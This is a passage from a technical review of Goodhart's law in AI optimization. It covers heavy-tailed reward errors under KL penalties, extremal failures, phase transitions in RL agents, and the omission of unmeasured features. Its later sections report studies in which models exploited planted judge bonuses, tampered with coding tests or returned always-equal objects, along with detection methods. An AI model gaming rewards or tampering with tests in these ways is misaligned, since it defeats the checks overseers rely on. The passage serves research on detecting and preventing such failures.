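Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result without requiring a bounded goal. They model optimization as keeping only the options that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. They assume that the goal and the error are independent, that the goal has a finite average, and that the error is subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions, the expected goal among the surviving options falls back to its average over all options, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as the threshold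 rises.

The proof relies on how flat a heavy tail is. At a very high threshold, an option of ordinary value needs a slightly larger error than a good option does, but the two errors are almost equally probable. Clearing the threshold is therefore very weak evidence of high value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post that sets out the same proof, explains the result by comparing how much selection pressure it takes to increase error and value. Doubling an error under the 1/x³ power law always takes 3 more bits of optimization, while going from three to six standard deviations of a normally distributed value takes about 20 more. Because increasing error takes far fewer bits, nearly all the optimization power goes into it.

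### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. They subtract a penalty from the score to keep the language model close to behaviour that the reward model can score reliably. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence of the trained model from the original, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made each answer.

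Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some trained models have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Their construction shifts a small share of answers to extreme rewards. Under the power law in the table, a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. Raising that to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average reward. The logarithm of this ten-million-fold increase is only about 16, and it applies to 1% of the answers, so the divergence is about 0.15. Making rewards above a million occur once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55.

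When the extreme rewards come from error, the goal does not improve, because nearly all the answers are unchanged and the few new ones score highly because of their errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent and the goal has no upper limit, however, gradually relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit.

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed-weight penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which may leave room for the goal to improve. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence, which some developers use. Under a cap, a model can trade off the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once rewards are very large, it gains more by exploiting larger errors and letting quality fall than by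 exploiting errors less often.

Penalizing Rényi divergence instead works better in some cases. Rényi divergence raises the ratio of new to old probability to a power before averaging, so a ten-million-fold increase incurs a large penalty even on a few answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a cap on Rényi divergence limits how far the average reward can rise if the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This covers some heavy tails but not power laws, and it limits the proxy without guaranteeing anything about the goal.

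In an experiment, they also made rewards heavy-tailed by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the goal. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The theory for KL penalties remains incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect reward model, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

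### Measurements on reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the written texts, but Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous.

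Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling scores highly. The strings they found were so improbable that producing the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would require more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The gains in the theorem, by contrast, require very little KL divergence. But a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

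Later work supports the finding for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they varied widely. But they scale rewards between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum, so their estimates are not relevant to the theorems above.

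The most direct test is to measure how often the top-scoring answers are correct. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one programming task. For three of them, choosing by score was clearly harmful from the start. With a Starling model of the size that Kwa and colleagues had tested, selection lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Choosing by a fourth model's scores helped when there were two programs to choose from but did harm when there were 32.

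The spread of the top scores was worse than guessing at predicting which combinations would fail, while a reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking right answers above wrong ones predicted the failures well. This makes the 2024 measurements less reassuring, because they covered only the shape of the scores.

### When the error depends on the goal

If error and goal are independent, selecting by score is never worse on average than picking at random, however heavy the tails are. A better option needs a smaller error to clear any threshold, so it is at least as likely as a worse option to do so. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives the proof. In the programming cases where selection did worse than chance, the errors cannot have been independent of correctness.

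Dependence between error and true quality may also explain why optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, as Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023. Kwa and colleagues find this result puzzling because independent, light-tailed errors should not have this effect. They suspect that answers with high errors also tend to have features people dislike, but allow that the reward models' errors in that study may have had heavier tails.

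Normal scores are enough for failure if the size of the error varies with the goal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score better on average but wrong ones vary more, a right answer tends to win when N is small and a wrong one when N is large. They put the crossover at about

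N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose right answers average one point more and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000 answers, and if they have one of 1.5, it comes at about seven. The formula is approximate, but it shows how much depends on a small difference in spread.

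*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and classifies outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal.

| Outcome | As selection on the proxy tightens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Proxy and goal stay correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation vanishes, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
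| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

These definitions of weak and strong differ from the 2024 ones. A power-law error that is independent of a bounded goal counts as strong Goodhart under the earlier definition, because the correlation turns negative. It counts only as weak Goodhart under the later one, because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the outcome is benign whatever their correlation, which affects only how fast the goal rises. If the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, each extra point of score raises the goal by about 0.67 points when goal and error are independent, 0.6 when their covariance is 0.5, and a full point when it is −0.5.

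The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error follows a power law arranged so that large errors occur when the goal is low. Stronger selection then drives the expected goal toward zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when the density of the error falls as 1/x³, and to an eighth when it falls as 1/x⁴. So when error and goal are linked, the heaviness of the tail is not a reliable measure of danger.

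An unbiased proxy is not enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal value is lower. As selection tightens, the expected goal value of the selected options falls without limit, because very high proxy scores come from the options where extreme errors are most common, which in this case are the worst ones.

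### Bounded rewards

The simplest remedy is to give the delegate a reward that is bounded or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty, because no answer can then get enough reward to offset the penalty for being so rare. Researchers who train systems on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without ill effect. But when the goal itself is heavy-tailed, clipping creates a new error. For example, a trading system trained on clipped profits could get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

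The bound must also apply to each reward separately. If a developer instead applies a bounded function to the average reward, the model soon gains little by raising the average further. It then does best by reducing its KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, it can do this by returning almost entirely to its original behaviour while keeping a few enormous rewards.

A delegate that picks the highest score needs a different kind of bound. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores, as Gui and colleagues point out, so squeezing all scores into a fixed range while keeping their order will not change the winner. A hard cap helps because it creates ties. In the table's power-law example, a cap of 2 points leaves 56% of the programs tied at the top, and 89% of those are sound. If the delegate picks among them at random, the company does far better than with the top scorer out of a million.

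Choosing the cap is hard because it requires information about true values. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points, but they needed labelled answers to choose it. Capping the score or the search is a crude form of mild optimization. Quantilizers are a more careful form.

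A natural bound can also be too high to help. The company's pass rate can't exceed 100%, but suppose one in 10,000 candidate programs is a lookup table of the test answers. A search of a million programs will find about a hundred of these, all with perfect scores, while the best program that isn't a lookup table passes nearly 99% of the tests.

### What a stronger delegate changes

A stronger delegate selects a smaller fraction of the options, so it reaches parts of the tail that nobody has checked. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of scores, so a defect confined to the top one in 100,000 won't show up until N is around 100,000. In one of their simulations, the error had a relatively thin tail for a heavy-tailed distribution, and results were still improving steadily when the test ended at N = 512, even though theory guarantees an eventual decline.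 A company that has had good results from choosing among 100 programs therefore can't conclude that choosing among a million is safe.

How the delegate uses the proxy matters more here than it does with normal errors. In the power-law example, a program that scores just above 2 has a 94% chance of being sound, while one that scores 100 has a 51% chance. A delegate that knows the error's distribution and treats the score as evidence will choose the first program, but one that treats the score as a target will choose the second. Garrabrant's advice to take the option with the highest proxy value is wrong in this case, even though the Goodhart failure is still purely regressional.

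A capable delegate may also make the errors heavy-tailed by changing its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown them. The measure used to choose among systems underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, and the errors appeared heavy-tailed. The best system by the goal was worth 56,539. The system that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, was worth only 986 by the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this result suggestive rather than strong evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Small differences between systems grow as they feed back through the user's behaviour, and a test on fixed data can't detect this.

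In an example with real reward models, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to find token sequences that a larger reward model would score highly, using a known attack whose outputs can be nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The reward kept rising, while a second reward model's score for the same text rose and then fell. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce much heavier tails once a delegate learns to search outside that text.

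## Extremal Goodhart: leaving the range where the proxy was checked

A reward model that scores ordinary text sensibly can give high scores to nonsense, because nobody trained it on nonsense. This is an extremal failure, in which the optimizer finds higher scores outside the range where people saw the proxy track the goal. An error that is independent of the goal can at worst make selection no better than a random draw, but extremal failure can make it worse than that, because the relationship between proxy and goal changes outside that range and high scores can go with very bad outcomes.

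### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In model insufficiency, the principal has summarized its observations with too simple a rule. They write this as

M = G(s) + G′(s),

where s is the state of the system and G′(s) is the part the rule gets wrong. G′ is small in the states the principal has observed and grows outside them. In their example, an analyst fits a low-degree polynomial and leaves out the higher-order terms because they are tiny in the data. Selection then moves to states where those terms are large.

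Suppose the goal depends on a setting s as G = s − 0.01s³, and the principal has tried only settings from 0 to 2. Over that range, the proxy M = s matches the goal with an error of at most 0.08. At s = 5 the proxy is 5 and the goal is 3.75. The goal peaks at about 3.85 near s = 5.8, returns to 0 at s = 10 and reaches −18.75 at s = 15, while the proxy keeps rising. The human appetite for sugar may have failed in a similar way. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the appetite evolved when sugar was scarce and correlated with good nutrition. Eating more sugar stopped being better once people could have as much as they liked.

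In a change of regime, the principal's rule is correct for everything it has observed, but a different rule applies above some threshold a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a

G = M + y when M > a

Here x and y are the gaps between goal and proxy on the two sides. Manheim and Garrabrant give one example from measurement and one from nature. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the damage at a given reading is worse than one would predict from lighter winds. The relationship between wind speed and height also differs between the air near the ground and the air above the atmospheric boundary layer.

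The company's tests can also produce a change of regime. If one candidate program in 10,000 is a lookup table, as before, then a higher pass rate is a good sign up to about 99%, but a pass rate above that is a very bad sign because only lookup tables score that high.

In the first version, a single formula holds everywhere, so precise enough measurements between 0 and 2 would reveal the cubic term. In the second, no amount of data from below the threshold would reveal anything about y.

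### A correlation inside a disc

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a small mathematical example in which a proxy correlates strongly with the goal but fails completely at the extreme. The proxy M and the goal G are jointly normal, but only options within a certain distance of the average are possible. Suppose M and G each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the possible options fill a disc of radius 5, so that M² + G² ≤ 25.

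The trend line is G = 0.8M, so each extra point on the proxy goes with 0.8 extra points on the goal. The line meets the edge of the disc where M² + 0.64M² = 25, at a proxy of about 3.9 and a goal of about 3.1. Past that point, the edge limits the goal to at most √(25 − M²). At a proxy of 4.5 the goal is at most 2.2, and at 5 it is 0.

The table compares what the trend line predicts with what a delegate gets by drawing options at random and keeping the top scorer.

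| Options searched | Typical winning score | Goal predicted by the trend | Average goal at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.65 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

A search of 100 million options does no better than a search of 100. The average goal value peaks at a score of about 3.65, just before the trend line reaches the edge, because the edge cuts off the best options first.

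A weak search is very unlikely to reach this turn. A search of 100 options has less than a 1% chance of finding any score above 3.65, and the trend line is almost exactly right up to a score of about 3. The correlation doesn't reveal the turn either. The disc leaves out only about one in 5,000 options from an unbounded normal distribution, and the correlation stays at 0.80.

Without the boundary, only the regressional shortfall remains, and more search always helps. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses this contrast to distinguish extremal from regressional failure.

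### Checks from the wrong range

Someone who both searches for options and judges them has some protection, because they can check the proxy on about the same range of options they search. Delegating the search removes that protection. The principal tests the proxy on options it can find or make itself, but the delegate then uses it on options the principal could not have found. MIRI warns that the breakdown may not be observable at all under weak optimization and tends to come "with little or no warning". The proxy can therefore pass every test the principal can set and still fail when the delegate uses it.

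More checking of the same kind gives limited protection against a large search. If the company examines 1,000 ordinary programs and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than three programs in 1,000 fail. A search of a million programs could still include about 3,000 that fail. To be equally confident that failures are rarer than one in a million, the company would have to check about three million programs and find no failures, which is more work than the search it delegated.

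The same gap appears when the judge is a machine. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how strong training pushes a language model toward outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data. The score for those outputs depends mostly on superficial features that accompanied quality in that data.

The company can also check the winning program itself on fresh orders. This check is a good safeguard when the principal can recognize a bad result and reject it before it does harm. It is much weaker when the principal delegated the work because it could not judge the result, or when the result is hard to undo.

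### Tiny errors under strong selection

In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant argues that any kind of optimization turns negligible probabilities into near certainties. A draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 times, but the highest of a million draws almost always does.

The same arithmetic applies to lookup tables. The chance that a search includes one is 1% for 100 programs, 63% for 10,000, and virtually 100% for a million. A lookup table outscores every other kind of program, so any search that includes one will select it. If the company ran its own 100-program search every week for a year, it would probably never see one.

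Garrabrant's other example concerns a small error in the target. An optimizer draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, its choice will be near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 the rest. If the target is 0.501 instead, those chances become 49% and 51%, a difference that would take thousands of trials to notice. A stronger optimizer that makes 10,000 draws will almost certainly choose a number close to 1 with the first target and close to 0 with the second, so the 0.002 error reverses its result.

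He concludes that strong optimization requires a mathematician's precision just to get roughly the right outcome. He does not ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he considers impossible. The argument applies only where the proxy ranks the rare bad options highly. If lookup tables failed most of the tests, a wider search would discard them more reliably. But a principal that has never seen a particular kind of failure doesn't know how the proxy will rank it.

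### Optimizing against a prior

A Bayesian would try to handle all this with a prior that allows for boundaries and new regimes. In the disc example, this works if the prior gives the true boundary substantial weight. Suppose a principal thinks the radius is either 5 or 10, with equal odds. It inspects 1,000 ordinary options, all within 5 of the average. This result is certain if the radius is 5 and about 81% likely if it is 10, so the probability of the smaller disc rises only from 50% to 55%. If the principal must fix a target score in advance, it will choose about 4, and options with that score are worth 2.6 on average.

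Suppose instead that it had started with a probability of 1% for the smaller disc. The same 1,000 observations would raise that probability only to about 1.2%. It would choose a score of 5 over a score of 4 and get a goal value of 0. The data hardly affect either decision. The *AISC team report* tentatively suggests that a good prior would have to include everything the designers know about where the proxy might stop working, even absolute rules such as not killing people. Such a prior would help only with boundaries the designers can name.

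A prior also becomes less reliable when a delegate searches for plans that the prior rates highly. MIRI asks whether anyone could trust a prior "to anticipate problems with proposals" under such a search. Suppose there are a million plans, of which 10,000 are disastrous, and the prior flags 99% of the disasters but misses 100. A plan picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being an unflagged disaster, which most people would call an excellent record. But if the prior rates some of those 100 above every sound plan, the delegate will choose one of them every time.

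MIRI's survey adds that human judgment would also fail under such conditions, so the problem would remain even if a system judged values exactly as a person does. Realizability, according to the survey, is an even greater concern here than in the regressional case. Demski concedes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that calibration does not solve this problem, because a learner has rarely encountered extreme values.

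In a simple simulation by the AISC team, the proxy tracked true value closely for safe actions and hardly at all for unsafe ones, and expected true value fell at the highest proxy scores. An agent with correct beliefs could avoid the unsafe actions, but one with approximate beliefs still ran into the failure, so the team looked at methods that optimize less strongly.

A delegate that treats the proxy as evidence may be better able than the principal to notice a boundary. If it searches 100 million options in the disc example, it will find about 550 with scores above 4, whereas an unbounded normal distribution would produce about 3,200. That shortfall is a sign of a boundary that no one could detect in a sample of 1,000. This delegate has a reason to investigate because it wants the goal, while one that treats the proxy as a target just takes the highest score it found.

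### Phase transitions in trained agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early experimental evidence that the proxy can fail abruptly. They used four simulated environments, covering highway traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward in each environment and constructed nine flawed proxies, then trained agents on the proxies by reinforcement learning and measured both rewards. To vary optimization power, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

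With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. The agents' behaviour usually became qualitatively different at the same size.

One clear case involves a highway with an entry ramp. The true reward penalizes long commutes, and the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway. If one car merges at 20 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed of all 21 is 27.6. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the others keep going at 30, the average is 28.6. Stopping therefore raises the proxy, even though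 the stopped car never finishes its commute.

Failure sometimes came without a transition, and larger models did not always fail. Larger glucose controllers reduced patients' medical risk but used more insulin, so they did worse on the true reward, the patient's expected cost, with no sudden change. In Riverraid, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly caused no failure as networks grew, but when one agent trained on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. A principal who had tested that proxy only on larger networks would have thought it safe.

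Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad ones. In three of the four environments where they tested this, the proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation, even for agents that were exploiting the difference. The ramp was the exception, so a principal who measured the correlation there might have had some warning.

They then tried to detect failing agents without using the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable agent in a traffic task, the best detectors correctly identified the unacceptable one 88.9% of the time. One of the same detectors was right 45.2% of the time in the pandemic task, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task.

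These experiments are limited evidence that the drops are sudden. They compare separate networks of different sizes, with 10 to 23 agents per task in the detection benchmark, so a drop between two neighbouring sizes does not show how the sizes in between would behave. But a principal who moves from one model to a much larger one also skips those sizes.

### Sudden or gradual

More recent studies mostly follow one language model through training, which shows the onset of the failure in more detail. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in an AI judge. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and its score without the bonus stood in for the goal. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in eight settings, each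 with one flaw.

In two settings the model never exploited the flaw. In the other six, it began to do so between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues describe the onset as gradual and used 12 thresholds to date it. The 12 estimates fell within 15 steps of each other in four runs, but spanned 46 and 142 steps in the other two. Once exploitation began, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. In the remaining run, the flaw rewarded a rigid format that the model had difficulty producing even when asked.

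A gradual change can look sudden to a principal who checks only a sample of answers. Suppose training doubles the odds of a shortcut every ten steps. The shortcut takes about 66 steps to grow from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, and about 66 more to reach one in two. A principal who reads 50 answers at each check has a 0.5% chance of seeing the shortcut at the start and a 39% chance halfway through. The principal therefore sees almost nothing for the first 66 steps, then finds the shortcut in about half the answers by the end of the next 66.

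Wang and colleagues also found that the model exploited a feature sooner if the feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training. On one set of tasks, a word preference that correlated slightly with success took hold at step 116, while self-praise, which correlated with failure, took until step 478. Six runs are few, but the pattern is a concern for a principal who trusts a proxy because it correlated with the goal early in training.

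Mid-training checks can mislead in other ways. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that could tamper with their tests. They tried to tamper and failed for about ten steps, went back to solving the problems honestly for the next fifteen, and then found a way of tampering that worked and kept using it. A check at step 20 would have found a model that seemed to have given up cheating. The pattern appeared with both models studied and across five random seeds.

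It can be hard to tell when the proxy failed, even afterwards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent whose reward included points for searching often and for citing sources. Reward and accuracy rose together at first, and then accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward was about 0.50. The paper dates the final separation of reward and accuracy to step 1302, but its log already shows the fall in accuracy at step 1000.

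Models don't always learn to exploit a flawed proxy on these timescales. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models with an exploitable proxy, and only two learned to exploit it. Models that had first been fine-tuned on examples containing the exploit almost never used it at the start of reinforcement learning, but used it regularly within 100 steps, and two of them ended with rates above 96%. Whether a proxy is safe to use can therefore depend on whether the model has already seen the exploit.

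There may be earlier signs inside the model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. Such a program defeats the measurement itself, so the case is partly causal as well as extremal.

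Beigi and colleagues asked saved copies of the model whether each of a fixed set of solutions was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. The model got better at answering before cheating became common, and its scores predicted later cheating even in copies that still rarely cheated. These scores gave better warning than Pan and colleagues' detectors, but Beigi's team had built the loopholes themselves and knew what to ask about. A principal facing a much more capable delegate would have to find the right questions without knowing where the loopholes are.

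## Targets that omit part of what matters

A proxy can be accurate about everything it measures and still fail because of what it leaves out. The company's tests check whether a program's output is correct, but the company also wants the program to respond quickly and keep customers' data private. If making the program slower would let it pass one more test, the score gives the delegate a reason to slow it down.

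### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that the principal values. More of any feature is better if the others stay the same, but all draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The principal can name only some of the features, so the proxy rises with those and does not depend on the rest. The delegate then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy score as high as it can.

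They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, even a delegate indifferent to it could lower it slightly without reducing the score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on a feature that the proxy rewards. So the delegate could not yet have reached the maximum score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is the sum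 of these two. They start at 1 each and the other two features start at 7 each, so true value is 16. No feature can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, true value climbs to 20, when all four features are at 5. If the system keeps going until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each. The proxy rises throughout, but true value falls from 20 to 14.1, which is less than at the start.

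Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving omitted features to their minimum may not be a mistake, since the principal might value them too little to mind. Their main theorem therefore adds two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must either exhaust the delegate's resources or push true value below any given level. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, full optimization drives true value below any given level.

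Among the states worth at least some level u, one has the highest proxy score. If a feature the proxy omits is still above its minimum in that state, the delegate could lower it a little further and raise the score. The state with the highest score of all must then be worth less than u. This is true of any optimization method that reaches the maximum.

### Neth's two conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about omitted features but thinks the main theorem uses the wrong condition. The paper gives an example with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. The proxy is x alone. Maximizing it raises x to log₂ 19, or about 4.25, but leaves y at zero, so true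 value is also about 4.25.

Maximizing x therefore lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2). The table follows the second case, assuming that the delegate uses up spare resources before it takes any from y.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
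| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last quarter of a point on the proxy costs two points of y.

Neth calls Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on true value and resources Compactness, and argues that it is both too weak and too strong. It holds in this example, yet the delegate that starts at (2, 2) raises true value, because y can't fall below zero. The theorem covers only what would happen if y could fall much further. Compactness also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which is always between 0 and 1. This ranks all the states as before, and a delegate that starts at (3, 3) still lowers true value, but Compactness no longer holds.

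He proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

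Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails from (2, 2). Neither holds if the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Putting everything into y then gives a true value of 10, the highest possible, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the shortfall from the best state, here about 2.40. A principal that could identify and maximize its true goal should be willing to give up as much as that to do so. Actual proxy loss is the shortfall from the starting point, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

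Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the delegate will drive y to its minimum, the condition only adds that states with minimal y are worse than the present one. But the principal can apply it by asking whether they would exchange what they have for the best possible world with none of a given feature. This is hard to answer for features they haven't thought of. Neth expects the condition to hold because the present world is already somewhat balanced, often for reasons we don't know. That argument is more persuasive for an established institution than for a program written from scratch, where there is little to lose.

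The model also relies on competition between features. One referee in NeurIPS's 2020 reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* objected that the paper relies heavily on the assumptions that utility and resource use strictly increase with every feature. If lowering an omitted feature frees nothing that helps the score, the delegate has no reason to lower it. Readable code, for example, may even help the delegate pass more tests. But a more capable delegate can probably find more ways to raise the score by sacrificing omitted features. It might raise its pass rate by training its program on customers' private records, when a weaker delegate may not know how to gain from sacrificing their privacy.

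### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the delegate could hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy would be a gain in true value. But the delegate would have to avoid affecting a large set of features that nobody has listed, and some features should be allowed to change. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that if the proxy omitted the height of a tree growing nearby, the delegate would have to keep cutting the tree back.

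Their other suggestion is for the principal to return at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the delegate off. If the delegate's behaviour has no limits, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because it might destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the score. They therefore assume an efficient delegate, which takes from omitted features only what it can spend on measured ones. The principal should measure the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value gained per extra unit of resources. Small enough steps then always increase true value.

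A step is small enough only if the delegate doesn't change the world too much before the principal next checks. Suppose Neth's world starts at x = 2 and y = 4, with a true value of 6. A unit of resources adds four times as much value in x as in y, so x is a good proxy for now. The principal checks once a week and switches the delegate off when x is no longer the better use of resources. A delegate that raises x by 0.1 a day runs for two weeks before the principal stops it, almost exactly at the best state, worth 6.64. A delegate that raises x by 1 a day pushes x to its maximum on the third day, and the world is worth 4.25 by the first check.

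If the principal also holds all other features constant and trades only between the most and least sensitive ones, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires the principal to measure any feature when trading it, and to know how much each contributes to true value. The principal is using a proxy because it can't do these things. Using several proxies can help, but not with a feature that none of them measures.

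Neth prefers a less demanding approach he calls chill optimization, in which the principal needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. When things start getting worse, the principal stops the delegate and looks for a better proxy. In the table, the principal would stop the delegate at a true value of about 6, which is below the best state but well above 4.25.

This approach is not guaranteed to reach the best state, or to produce any gain at all, since true value may fall from the first step. The principal may also notice the decline late. If x has already reached 4.17 by then, true value is down to 5.17. When things get worse, the principal also has to work out whether the delegate or something unrelated is responsible. Neth still considers the approach plausible for public policy and for AI, provided the AI system lets people switch it off. He thinks ensuring this is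 probably easier than building the right proxy for every state.

### Why competence causes the harm

Neth's example has only two features, so a principal could fix the proxy by adding y. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a principal must put into a proxy to make it safe for an extremely capable delegate.

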